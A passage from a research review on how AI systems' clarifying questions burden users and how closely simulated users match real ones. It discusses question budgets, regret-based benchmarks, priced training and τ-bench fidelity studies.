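The value score accounted for nearly all of the agreement on the equal-count pairs. Alone, it predicted the more tiring conversation 73.6% of the time, compared with 57.3% for readability and 56.7% for the number of words in the questions, neither of which was clearly better than chance. But the paired conversations differed very little in readability, so this is weak evidence that reading effort doesn't matter.

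Zhang and colleagues also chose equal-count pairs whose attention costs differed by at least half a unit, which made agreement easier. The bigger limitation is that the annotators only read the conversations, without being interrupted or having to look anything up. The 75% figure shows that the attention cost tracks how tiring a conversation looks to a reader, which may differ from how tiring it is to take part in.

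### What the limits saved

Without a limit, the models sent an average of 2.84 optional requests per task. The table compares the limits with unrestricted asking.

| Messages allowed | Attention cost saved | Total reward kept | Gain from asking kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 86% | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 92% | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 94% | 80% |

The last two columns differ so much because the models earned about 35 of their 49 reward points without asking anything. When limited to one message, they kept 86% of the total reward but lost half of the roughly 14 points that asking questions had added.

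The savings also look smaller if the required requests count, since the user had to answer about 3.7 of them per task under the limits. When the team counted each one as a unit, the savings fell to 38%, 27% and 17%. These figures are probably closer to the relief a user would feel.

Because the limit applied to messages, a model could have evaded it by putting several questions in one message. With one message allowed, 64% of messages contained more than one question, up from 53% without a limit. But the total number of individual questions still fell by 68%, so bundling explains little of the drop in messages.

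Bundling questions mattered in online shopping, where one message can ask about size, colour and price. A single message kept 93% of the gain from asking in shopping tasks, but only 20% to 35% in the other three kinds of task. In research tasks where the user held up to 20 hidden clues, limits of one to eight questions reduced the cost by only 15.6% and lowered the reward by 3.1 points.

### Which models ask efficiently

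The table shows six of the eight models. Gain per unit is the reward that asking added, divided by its attention cost.

| Model | Reward without asking | Reward with no limit | Cost with no limit | Gain per unit, no limit | Gain per unit, limit of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 51.5 | 74.4 | 2.95 | 7.8 | 8.9 |
| Grok 4.6 | 36.3 | 66.0 | 4.08 | 7.3 | 9.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 40.5 | 53.4 | 4.29 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
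| Llama 3.3 70B | 25.0 | 29.1 | 1.82 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 42.4 | 57.0 | 7.75 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 38.0 | 48.9 | 6.72 | 1.6 | 1.9 |

Grok 4.3 took nearly twice as much of the user's attention as Grok 4.6 and gained half as much from asking. Llama 3.3 already asked little, and the limit removed most of its small gain without saving the user much attention. Gain per unit of attention, like success rate, depends partly on how well a model uses the answers.

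The contrast is largest in the telephone-support tasks, where GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per task and gained 5.5 points, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. But GPT-6 Astra also sent about 12 exempt messages per task, so the user had to deal with far more than 1.6 questions.

Telling a model to ask sparingly reduced the burden on the user by only 16%. Another test added a filter meant to let through only worthwhile questions. Under the same message limit, the judge rated three GPT models' questions as less valuable with the filter than without it, and the models scored 4.6 fewer points for the same burden on the user.

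The chart suggests why. The filter scores a question by how much it should raise the probability of the most likely intent, and the score has to exceed 0.27. The most likely destination starts at 0.25. After question A, it is 0.5 whatever the answer. After question B, it is 1 a quarter of the time and one third otherwise, which also averages 0.5. The filter would therefore give both questions a score of 0.25 and reject them, although B is worth asking and A is not. (The team adapted the filter from another method, which it did not test in its original setting.)

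### Fewer repeated questions, and some missing ones

Zhang and colleagues had more success with a reviewer that checks each proposed question against a record of what the user has said, then approves, rewrites or blocks it. Under the same limits, the reviewer reduced attention cost by a further 13% with little loss of reward. It removed 20% of the questions that the judge had rated 4 or below for value, but only 5% of those rated 8 or above.

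The record of the user's answers helped most in reducing repeated questions. In telephone support, GPT-6 Astra's repeated requests for the user's phone number fell from 36% to 18% when the reviewer could see more of the recent conversation, and to 1% when it had a record of the user's exact words.

In online shopping, the reviewer blocked too many questions. It treated the waist size as known if the product page listed several, although the shopper hadn't said which one they wanted. Nearly 95% of the questions it blocked there were about requirements that the shopper had not disclosed. A low attention cost can therefore mean that a system asked well or that it failed to ask, so the team also measured the share of hidden requirements that the shopper disclosed. Even with no limit, the shopper disclosed only 31.1% of them to the models, so unasked questions were a bigger problem in these tasks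 than unnecessary ones.

The rule for the simulated user's replies also affected the results. With GPT-6 Astra and one message allowed, the review step raised the reward by 11.7 points when the user disclosed only what the agent asked for, but lowered it by 2.5 points under the benchmark's original instructions to the user. Those instructions also reduced the measured burden of GPT-6 Astra's unrestricted questions by 47%, with no change to the model.

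### Charging for the assistant's words

Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *One More Turn, Less Regret*, built RegretBench, a benchmark that scores whole conversations. A system earns 1 if it identifies what the user meant and 0 if it doesn't, and then loses points for costs and penalties:

$$R = U - C - P.$$

The penalties $P$ cover faults such as repeated questions and questions that don't help distinguish the possible intents. *Regret* is the difference between the system's score and the score of a reference planner that chooses its questions using the list of possible intents.

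For example, suppose each question about the chart lowers the score by 0.05 and the utilities are the same as before. The best plan is to ask only B, which scores 0.95. Exporting an image without asking scores 0.75, a regret of 0.20. Asking both A and B scores 0.90, a regret of 0.05. Asking only A scores 0.70, a regret of 0.25, which is higher than for asking nothing.

RegretBench calculates the cost $C$ differently, by multiplying the number of tokens (words or parts of words) that the assistant produces by a fixed weight. This can rank systems in the wrong order if the aim is to save the user effort. GPT-5 Mini and Llama 4 Maverick both identified the user's intent about 77% of the time. GPT-5 Mini asked fewer questions (1.18 per conversation, compared with 1.63) and incurred smaller penalties. But its token cost was higher (0.184, compared with 0.139), so Llama got the higher score, 0.565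 to 0.550. GPT-5 Mini would have scored higher if $C$ had been based on the number of questions instead of tokens.

The metric counts the assistant's tokens but not the simulated user's. A question that needs a paragraph in reply therefore scores the same as one that needs a yes or no, provided the assistant writes the same amount. The assistant's tokens are a reasonable measure of what it costs to run, and they capture some of the user's reading, but they measure little of the work of answering.

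Difficult users also made conversations longer. When Qwen 3.5 Flash talked to a simulated user that sometimes contradicted itself, the average number of questions rose from 1.07 to 2.33. Tests with only cooperative users may therefore underestimate how much other users have to answer.

### Flagging unnecessary questions

Pu and colleagues used a language model to flag conversations in which an agent asked too much, meaning that it repeated questions, asked about information already in the task, or asked at least three questions that brought little improvement. Among runs that included questions, the share flagged was 38% for GPT-5.2, 22% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 15% for Claude Opus 4.5, 12% for Gemini 3 Pro and 8% for Gemini 3 Flash.

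These flags detect only waste, so a necessary question raises no flag, even if it takes the user an hour to answer. The test for little improvement can also flag an agent that asks good questions but uses the answers badly.

The judge counts bundling several questions into one message as a separate fault, and this was the most common problem it found. But in the shopping tasks that Zhang and colleagues tested, bundling gave nearly all the benefit of asking with only one interruption. Three short questions in one message may well suit someone who struggles to resume work after an interruption, even if each question would be easier to answer separately.

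Pu and colleagues also varied what they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 about the user's availability. The table shows the results of 300 runs for each description.

| Description of the user | Questions asked | Gain in task progress |
|---|---|---|
| Very busy, interrupt only to avoid a factual failure | 124 | 16.7 points |
| None | 186 | 23.3 points |
| Doing other work but available | 241 | 23.8 points |
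| Waiting to answer questions | 266 | 25.6 points |

Removing the first description added 62 questions and 6.6 points. Using the last description instead of none added another 80 questions but only 2.3 points. The model evidently left out many of its less useful questions when the user was described as busy. However, the experiment did not measure a busy person's time, and the team acknowledges that it did not quantify the burden of interaction.

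### Training with a stated price

Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, gave a model explicit prices and trained it to respond to them. The reward is

$$R = \text{accuracy} - \alpha n - \beta w,$$

where $n$ is the number of clarifying questions, $w$ is the number of words in the final answer, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are their prices. Accuracy runs from 0 to 100, and the price of a question was 0, 2 or 20 points. On this scale question B has a value of 25 points, so it would be worth asking even at the highest price.

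The penalty per word matters because a system can avoid asking a question by covering several possibilities, such as by exporting both chart files. A reward that penalized only questions would encourage this, even though it gives the user more to read.

The model held many conversations with a simulated user under different penalties for asking a question. It was then trained on the approaches that earned the highest average reward at each penalty. The table shows how often each model asked a question on AmbigQA, a set of factual questions with several possible meanings.

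| Price per question | Trained Gemma 2 9B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54.8% | 23.6% | 33.9% |
| 2 | 42.7% | 34.2% | 29.8% |
| 20 | 18.3% | 49.6% | 22.4% |

The Gemini models' prompts included the prices, but the models had no special training. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more as the price of a question rose. The trained model responded sensibly to prices, including ones that were not used in training. On ambiguous questions, it also answered more accurately than the same model without training (19.9 compared with 16.2), although it asked less often.

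The model learned to ask less often more reliably than it learned which questions to drop. Berant and colleagues worked out when raising the penalty for asking from 0 to 20 should change the decision to ask, and compared this with the changes the model made. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the model scored 0.47 on AmbigQA and 0.60 on the financial conversations in PACIFIC.

The researchers chose the penalties for asking questions, so the experiment can't show whether 2 or 20 points is realistic for any real user. They leave estimating penalties from people's preferences to future work. The penalty for a question is also the same whether it takes one second or ten minutes to answer.

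### What the measures leave out

The chart shows the differences most clearly. The attention cost depends on a judge's scores, so suppose each single question gets 18 out of 20 for readability and 10 out of 10 for value. The long request gets 10 for readability and 5 for value, and a repeated question gets 0 for value.

| What the system asks | Messages | Words | Attention cost |
|---|---|---|---|
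| "Is it for professional printing?" | 1 | 5 | 1.1 |
| The same question twice | 2 | 10 | 3.2 |
| "Please give the destination, pixel size, resolution, background colour and deadline." | 1 | 11 | 2.0 |
| "What resolution does the print shop require?" | 1 | 7 | 1.1 |

A fixed penalty per message follows the first column of numbers, and RegretBench's cost roughly follows the second. A fixed penalty treats the long request the same as a single yes-or-no question, and a word count penalizes the repeated question slightly less than the long request. The attention cost avoids both problems, but it treats the first and last questions the same, although the user can answer the first in a second and may have to make a phone call to answer the last. The judge's "answer effort" criterion covers only whether the user can answer without decoding jargon.

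Measuring that difference requires observing people as they answer questions. The older records of search clicks and replies to bug reports help only a little, since they rarely show whether people ignored a question because it was hard.

None of the four studies of budgets, regret, flags and stated prices recorded how long people took to answer a question, or how tiring they found it just afterward. Zhang and colleagues recommend experiments in which people use different agents and report their effort, fatigue and willingness to continue. Response times would also be useful, because they would include work that doesn't appear in a transcript, such as making a phone call to find the answer.

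### Why one price doesn't fit everyone

Even an accurate measure of effort would not settle how many questions a system should ask. Suppose a wrong chart file takes four minutes to replace and an image is the wrong file a quarter of the time, so question B saves one minute on average. An owner who is watching the screen can answer in five seconds and should welcome the question. For an owner in a meeting, the question isn't worthwhile if the interruption takes three minutes. If the wrong file would ruin an expensive print run, both owners would want the system to ask. A fixed penalty per question would be wrong for at least one of these cases. Ta and colleagues similarly note, about their own scores, that extra confirmation may be preferable when the stakes are high.

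The best limit also depends on the model. Zhang and colleagues calculated it for a user who would give up three reward points to avoid one unit of attention cost. The limit was two or three messages for the three most efficient models and one for the other five.

Researchers can avoid choosing a price by reporting success at several levels of burden. These points, calculated from the averages in the same study, form such a curve:

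| Messages allowed | Attention cost | Reward | Extra reward per extra unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 35.4 | – |
| 1 | 1.2 | 42.3 | 5.8 |
| 2 | 2.1 | 45.4 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 46.6 | 1.7 |
| No limit | 4.4 | 49.4 | 1.8 |

Readers can then choose a limit based on how many points they would give up to spare the user one unit of effort. At five points, the best limit is one message, since the first message is worth more than that and the second is worth less. At 2.5 points, the best limit is two messages, and at one point it is better to have no limit.

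A curve also shows when the better system depends on how many questions the user will answer. Without asking, GPT-5.4 earned 40.5 points and Grok 4.6 earned 36.3. With up to three messages, Grok 4.6 earned 62.3 and GPT-5.4 earned 49.5, and the two took a similar amount of the user's attention. GPT-5.4 is therefore better for a user who refuses all questions, and Grok 4.6 is better for one who will answer a few. A benchmark that reported only one point on each curve would rank the same model first for both users.

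## How closely simulated users match real ones

GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.6 got those scores with a simulated customer. Their scores with real customers could differ, depending on the *fidelity gap*, the measured difference between simulated and real users in behaviour, task outcomes or ratings. People who call a simulator realistic may mean any of the three, and a simulator can match real users on one but not the others.

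A simulated user can match a real one in style, in the information it gives, or in its ratings, and a match in one doesn't guarantee a match in the others. Suppose the system asks a chart's owner, "Is it for your slides?" If the chart is for an email, a real owner types "no" and a simulated one writes "No, but thank you so much for checking!" The styles differ, but the system exports an image in both cases. If the chart is for the print shop, the real owner writes "no, not slides" and the simulated one "no, print shop". These replies are equally short and polite, so most measures of style would score them as a close match, but only the simulated owner gets a usable file, because only that reply mentions the print shop. Ratings can also differ. A real owner who gets the right file after five questions may be annoyed, while a simulated one may give the system full marks.

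The overall success rate with simulated users may match the rate with real users even if the simulator is wrong about how hard most tasks are. If it makes hard tasks look harder and moderate tasks look easier, the errors can cancel out in the average.

### The same tasks with 451 people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* compares people and simulators on τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. In each task, the customer gets written instructions, such as to book a flight, and the agent gets a database, tools and company rules. A program then checks whether the database ended up in the expected state. In the study, 451 people played the customer, with three conversations for each of the 165 tasks, and 31 language models played the same customers. The agent was always GPT-5.2, so the customer was the main thing that changed.

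The team combines its results in an index from 0 to 100 with six equally weighted parts. Four of them compare behaviour: communication style, how the customer gives information, clarification, and reactions to errors. Each part averages several measures, such as the share of messages with three words or fewer. If a measure is $M$ for the simulator and $H$ for people, its score is

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}\times 100.$$

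The fifth part compares outcomes through a *calibration error*. The team sorts the tasks into five bins by difficulty and averages the gap in success rates:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{5}\frac{|S_b|}{N}\,\bigl|\hat p_{\text{sim}}(b)-\hat p_{\text{human}}(b)\bigr|.$$

Here $S_b$ is the set of tasks in bin $b$, $N$ is the number of tasks, and $\hat p$ is the agent's success rate with simulated or human customers. The last part compares ratings. People filled in a survey after each conversation, a language model rated the same conversations, and MAE is the average difference between the two on a scale from 0 to 1. The index is then

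$$\text{USI} = \tfrac{1}{6}\bigl(D_1+D_2+D_3+D_4+100(1-\text{ECE})+100(1-\text{MAE})\bigr).$$

The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Groups of people compared with each other in the same way scored 92.7. The table shows some of the behaviour behind the difference, with Dice scores calculated from these averages.

| Behaviour | People | Simulator | Dice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages of three words or fewer | 29.0% | GPT-4o: 1.0% | 7 |
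| Messages with a polite phrase | 15.3% | GPT-4o: 49.0% | 48 |
| Messages that hedge ("I think", "maybe") | 7.3% | GPT-4o: 14.6% | 67 |
| Messages that change approach | 8.4% | GPT-4o: 19.1% | 61 |
| Messages that express certainty | 1.0% | UserLM-8B: 10.6% | 17 |
| Order numbers, emails and similar details per message | 2.6 | UserLM-8B: 4.8 | 70 |

In one task, a person and GPT-4o each played a customer who wants to return an air purifier. The agent asked for a name, a postcode and, if the customer had it, the order number. The person typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o gave the name and postcode in full sentences and added that the customer didn't remember the order number. GPT-4o finished in three turns, while the person took eight.

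The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, succeeding in up to 77.8% of conversations. The team describes this as an "easy mode", in which simulated customers volunteer what the agent needs and rarely lose patience. With four models that other researchers had trained to imitate people or users, including UserLM-8B, the agent succeeded less often than it did with people. The team attributes this to those models' difficulty in following the instructions, so a lower success rate does not necessarily mean that a simulator is more realistic.

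### What the index does and doesn't measure

The part called "clarification" covers the customer's own questions and hedges, such as "what do you mean?", "maybe" and "are you sure?". It doesn't measure whether a simulator answers the agent's questions as a person would. GPT-5-mini had the best clarification score, 83.1, and could still answer every question about a chart with the whole hidden specification. The information part is more relevant to clarifying questions, since it measures how many details a customer gives in each message and how much they say at the start, but it pools every message, whether or not the agent had just asked something. Only one item directly concerns poor questions, a count of complaints such as "you already asked", and the team combines it with other kinds of pushback.

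The Dice score also gives rare behaviours a lot of weight, so a gap of less than one percentage point can score worse than a gap of 33. In a smaller test on 50 tasks, people asked for clarification in 0.8% of their messages and GPT-5-mini in practically none, which scores 0. People were polite in 11% of their messages and GPT-5-mini in 44%, which scores 40.

The parts of the index often disagree. In this table, behaviour is the average of the four behavioural parts.

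| Customer | Behaviour | Calibration error | Agreement on ratings | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, compared with other people | 92 | 0.081 | 97.4 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 73 | 0.119 | 74.3 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 72 | 0.172 | 72.1 | 73.5 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 52 | 0.143 | 78.3 | 61.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 49 | 0.081 | 72.7 | 60.3 |
| HumanLM-opinion | 35 | 0.192 | 61.6 | 46.9 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet predicted the agent's success with people as well as another group of people did, but GPT-5.1, which predicted success poorly, behaved much more like people. Claude 3 Haiku agreed best with people's ratings but had the worst score of all 31 models for communication style. A researcher who only needs success rates would therefore choose a different simulator from one who wants realistic conversations. The index would not lead them to either choice, because two thirds of its score comes from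 behaviour.

The human score of 97.4 for ratings looks too high to be a fair ceiling. A one-point disagreement on a five-point scale counts as an error of 0.25, so people who had held separate conversations would have to give the same rating about nine times in ten to average an error of 0.026. The team may have compared group averages for people but individual ratings for the models. If the true ceiling were 75, the human index would be about 89, and the gap with the best simulator would narrow from 17 points to 13.

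The team tried to make GPT-5-mini behave more like a person by prompting it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back, and show frustration after errors. Politeness fell from 44% to 28% of messages, closer to the human 11%. But hedging rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and the model showed less emotion instead of more. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29. This was one prompt and one model, so a better prompt might work, but it shows that a prompt can correct a simulator's most visible faults and still make its results less accurate.

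### Errors that cancel out

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) also used τ-bench, with GPT-4o as the agent. It first changed only the model simulating the customer, on all 115 retail tasks. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two developers testing the same agent with different simulators could therefore report success rates nearly 9 percentage points apart.

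To compare simulated users with people, the team ran GPT-4o as both agent and customer five times on each task. They then picked three tasks at each of the six possible success rates, from 0 out of 5 to 5 out of 5. Participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each completed four of these 18 tasks. The calibration error is again the average gap between simulated and human success, here across the six success rates.

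The simulated success rate on the 18 tasks is 50% by design. With the American participants it was 45.2%, a difference of only 4.8 points, but the calibration error was 15.1. The agent succeeded with people 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had always failed with the simulator, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded with the simulator 60% of the time. The simulator made the hardest tasks look too hard and moderate ones too easy, and much of this error cancelled out in the average.

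Part of the pattern probably comes from how the team chose the tasks. An agent with a true success rate of 30.8% will fail all five runs about one time in six, and picking tasks with no successes favours such cases. The team then used the same five runs as the simulator's score, so some of the gap at the lowest level may come from bad luck in those runs rather than a difference between GPT-4o and people. Good luck would have the opposite effect at the highest level. Scoring the simulator on new runs of the chosen tasks would have removed this problem. The levels also seem unstable, since 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different level when the team told the simulated customer to be less polite, although overall success fell only from 50.0% to 46.7%.

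### Who the simulator stands for

The errors also differed between groups of people. Seshadri and colleagues recruited White Americans who mostly speak Standard American English and Black Americans who mostly speak African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with the first of these groups and 39.4% with AAVE speakers. The calibration errors were 11.7 and 20.3. The gap in success remained significant after the team accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty, and it was largest among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1% against 33.4%. (The oldest group of AAVE speakers had only 22 participants.)

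The error for AAVE speakers could be larger even if the simulator doesn't imitate them especially badly. The simulator supplies the same set of success rates for everyone, averaging 50%. If the agent succeeds with a group 39.4% of the time, that group will differ from the simulator by about 10.6 points on average, which accounts for about half of the 20.3-point error. Either way, a benchmark with one simulated customer reports a single success rate that is too high for the people the agent serves worst.

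Among participants aged 18 to 34, success was 46.2% in India, 43.7% in Nigeria and 43.5% in Kenya. The differences were not statistically significant. Giving the simulated customer a local name and city reduced the calibration error by 7.9 points for India, barely changed it for Nigeria, and raised it by 8.6 points for Kenya. Asking it to be less polite improved the match for AAVE speakers, Indians and Kenyans but worsened it for speakers of Standard American English and Nigerians, and no adjustment of this kind has yet worked for everyone.

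The team also read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people, matched for difficulty, to see who caused each failure. The agent alone was at fault in 48.9% of the simulated conversations and 24.5% of the human ones, and the customer alone in 40.0% and 62.2%. The human customers misunderstood things, left requests half finished or were ambiguous. A good clarifying question might prevent such failures, so a simulator that rarely causes them gives an agent fewer chances to benefit from asking.

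### Where the two studies disagree

The studies used the same benchmark and both tested GPT-4o as a customer, but they give rather different impressions of it.

| | *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* | Seshadri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | GPT-5.2 | GPT-4o |
| Tasks done by people | 165, airline and retail | 18, retail |
| Participants | United States | United States, India, Kenya, Nigeria |
| Source of difficulty levels | Average over all simulators | Five runs with GPT-4o |
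| Success with people | 63.6% | 45.2% (US) |
| Calibration error of GPT-4o | 9.6 points | 15.1 points (US) |
| Main direction of error | Success too high | Too low on the hardest tasks, too high on moderate ones |

The error of 9.6 is close to the 8.1 difference between groups of people, while the error of 15.1 has no such baseline. Some of the difference between the two errors probably comes from the method. Averaging over 31 simulators gives steadier difficulty levels than averaging over five runs of one simulator, and larger bins let more individual errors cancel. A stronger agent may also cope better with unhelpful customers.

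The human data also differ. The 451-person study kept only conversations in which GPT-5 judged that the participant had played the role properly and answered the survey thoughtfully. In a trial on 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected 15, including 6 that a researcher had judged acceptable. The filter probably removed some of the most careless or confused customers, and some of the failures with them. Without it, the 63.6% might have been lower and the "easy mode" effect larger than the study reports.

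Seshadri and colleagues found that GPT-4o's messages were about as long as people's, averaging 13.4 words, compared with 11.2 to 14.8 for the various groups of people. The other study found that GPT-4o sent far fewer short messages than people did. Both findings can be true, because people mix one-word replies with long explanations, and an average hides that mixture. Both studies found that simulated customers are too polite. In Seshadri and colleagues' study, 39.2% of GPT-4o's messages contained polite phrases, compared with 19.9% of people's.

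### People with needs of their own

The participants in both studies were role-playing. In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) compared simulators with people who were using a chatbot for their own purposes. They collected about 1,000 conversations from two public chatbot logs, covering 16 subjects from nutrition to job applications. They summarised each person's task in a phrase, such as writing a résumé for an accounts job, and had seven simulators attempt the same task with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant.

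Real users wrote 150 words per conversation on average. GPT-4o-mini wrote 418 when told only to act as a human user, and GPT-5.2 wrote 2,102, or about 300 per message, when given a detailed persona matched to the task. The simulated users gave much more positive feedback and revealed more about their relationships, past and plans, details they had to invent because the task summary was so short. Real users mostly asked for information or a finished piece of writing, while simulated users often asked how to do the task themselves.

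Adding a persona made all three prompted models disclose personal information less realistically. For GPT-5.2, the difference between the kinds of personal information it revealed and those real people revealed rose from 58.0 to 91.5, where 0 is a perfect match. UserLM-8B, a model trained on real users' messages, came closer at 22.7. However, its training data overlaps with the test conversations, and its messages are shorter partly because a setting rejects any over 25 words.

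This comparison can't show whether simulators stop at the right time, so it is little use for setting how patient a simulator should be. It included only real conversations with at least four turns, forced the simulators to continue for four, and cut them off after ten.

Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, used a larger sample, with 5,000 coding conversations and 5,000 writing conversations from one of the same logs. They wanted to know whether 24 simulators reproduce the whole range of users, including the unusual ones. Their method has four steps:

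1. A language model describes how the user behaved in each conversation, including how they made requests, gave background and responded to the assistant.
2. Another model turns each description into a numerical vector.
3. An algorithm sorts the real and simulated vectors into 500 clusters of similar behaviour.
4. The team compares the share of real conversations in each cluster, $P(c)$, with the share of simulated ones, $Q(c)$.

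The comparison uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the shares are identical:

$$JS(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_c P(c)\log\frac{P(c)}{M(c)}+\tfrac12\sum_c Q(c)\log\frac{Q(c)}{M(c)},\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q).$$

The gap between simulated and real users grows when a simulator omits something people do or does something people don't. If half of chart owners reply in one word and half explain themselves, a simulator that always explains itself leaves out the half who reply in one word, even if each of its replies looks human.

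As a baseline, the team measured the divergence between real users with similar goals, which was 0.028 for coding and 0.020 for writing. Even the best simulators diverged more from real users, with Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.246 for coding and UserLM-8B at 0.411 for writing. A simple classifier using these behaviour vectors could tell real from simulated users at least 90.9% of the time. When the team compared the raw text of the conversations instead, every simulator looked close to real, apparently because the conversations shared topics and vocabulary.

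In coding, Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced users who reject a solution or ask for an alternative. It mostly missed the terse, businesslike users and invented ones who exchange greetings and thank the assistant warmly. People were also terse on τ-bench, but participants in a paid study have a reason to type as little as possible. People using a chatbot for their own purposes are brief too, so payment alone doesn't explain it.

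In both log studies, the simulators talked to a different assistant than the people in the logs did, so some of the difference in gratitude or feedback may be a response to different answers. The τ-bench studies avoid this problem.

Mehri and colleagues also found that simulators resemble each other. In 30% of the comparisons between two simulators, the divergence was below 0.10. Getting the same result with five simulators is therefore weaker evidence than five independent tests would be. Choosing at random between two dissimilar simulators, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, for each coding conversation slightly reduced the divergence from real users, from 0.246 to 0.226, which is still about eight times the human baseline.

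A simulator that is good for one kind of task may be poor for another. HumanLM-opinion almost tied with Gemini 3.1 Pro for coding, at 0.247, but on τ-bench it came last of the 31 models and Gemini 3.1 Pro came 27th. The two studies measure behaviour differently, so the ranks aren't strictly comparable, but reversals this large suggest that researchers need to check a simulator against people on the task they intend to use it for.

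### When a model gives the ratings

A *model judge* is a language model that grades questions, answers or conversations in place of a human rater. Model judges produced many of the scores in earlier sections, including those for answerability and attention cost.

In the 451-person study, the participants and GPT-5.1 both rated the participants' conversations with the agent. GPT-5.1 overestimated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the rating scale and the agent's overall performance by 18%. It also gave higher ratings than the participants did for willingness to use the agent again, but slightly lower ratings for whether the agent had completed the task. Because these errors differ in size and direction, a researcher can't correct them by subtracting a constant from every rating.

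The automatic database check didn't reflect people's opinions either. When the check recorded a failure, people still considered the task successful 70.6% of the time. When it recorded a success, they considered the task failed or only partly done 33% of the time. They were therefore roughly as likely to consider the task successful either way. People aren't necessarily right in these cases, since some may not have noticed that the agent changed the wrong item, but later audits also found mistakes in the benchmark's tasks and checks. The survey also asked whether the agent had asked too many clarifying questions and how much effort the answers took. The ratings were distributed almost identically after recorded successes and failures, so success rates are of almost no use for judging how burdensome people found the questions.

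*AGENT-CQ* (Siro, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested CrowdLLM, a judge of clarifying questions. CrowdLLM prompts GPT-4o to act as a strict, a typical and a lenient judge, and averages their scores. It rates each question from 1 to 10 on seven qualities, including clarity, usefulness and complexity. To check these ratings, the team had 30 crowd workers rank five questions for each request from most to least helpful. Language models wrote four of the questions, and the fifth came from the human-written ClariQ dataset.

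CrowdLLM and the workers both ranked questions from GPT-4 run at several randomness settings first and human-written questions last. The workers gave the human-written questions an average rank of about 4 out of 5. Two random rankings of five systems would agree on both first and last place one time in twenty, so this is fair evidence that CrowdLLM can tell very good systems from very bad ones. The three judges disagreed about the order in the middle. The workers also only read the questions, and had no information need of their own to describe in an answer.

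People and CrowdLLM each judged 100 pairs of answers, with one answer from a person and one simulated by GPT-3.5, and either chose the better answer or called it a tie.

| Quality | Agreement among people | Agreement of CrowdLLM with people |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 89% | 53% |
| Relevance | 86% | 73% |
| Usefulness | 73% | 68% |
| Overall quality | 79% | 75% |

CrowdLLM agreed with people on usefulness and overall quality nearly as often as people agreed with each other. It did far worse on naturalness, even though its three judges agreed with each other most on that quality. The judges are three prompts to one model, so they can all make the same mistakes about how people talk, and their agreement doesn't show that people would agree with them. A judge like this would be particularly unsuitable for deciding whether a simulated user sounds real.

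The judge's overall score for a question correlated strongly with its score for usefulness (0.90) but hardly at all with its score for complexity (0.08). Siro and colleagues define complexity as unnecessary technical terms or assumed knowledge that could burden the user. "Does the destination need CMYK colour?" fits that definition quite well, but a question like that could apparently get a high overall score as long as its answer would be useful. The questions in the test may have varied little in complexity, but even so, the overall score shouldn't be read as a measure of whether a user could answer.

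### What role-players can stand for

People playing customers on τ-bench still type, misread, forget and get irritated as people normally do, so they are good evidence of how users word their replies, how much information they volunteer, and how they react when an agent makes a mistake. They can also show that an agent works less well with some groups of speakers, as they did in the four-country study.

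These studies are much weaker evidence about what people know. Seshadri and colleagues told participants not to make up information beyond the instructions, and the other study used GPT-5 to check for made-up information. A participant told only to export the chart for a print shop couldn't say whether the background should be white, although the owner with the coloured paper could. Comparing a simulator with role-players therefore can't show which questions the simulator wrongly refuses to answer, because both work from the same incomplete specification.

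Role-playing can also create mistakes. A participant may skip a line of the instructions and ask for the wrong keyboard, while a real shopper usually remembers which one they want. Some of the 62.2% of failures that Seshadri and colleagues traced to customers may be of this kind. Role-players also lose no money if the agent cancels the wrong flight, so they have little reason to check its work. And because they are paid to finish the conversation, they may tolerate questions that would make a real customer leave.

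People in the chatbot logs have real needs, but nobody wrote those needs down beforehand. Researchers can only reconstruct them from the conversation, so they can compare behaviour but can't score the result against a hidden specification. A study could combine real needs with a specification by asking people to bring their own task, recording what they want before the conversation, and letting them judge the result afterwards.

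### Whether rankings survive

Many researchers use simulators only to find out which system is better, and a ranking can be right even when every score is wrong. If a simulator added 10 points to every system's success rate, the ranking wouldn't change. But the ranking can be wrong if the simulator raises some systems' scores more than others', which is likely when the systems ask different questions.

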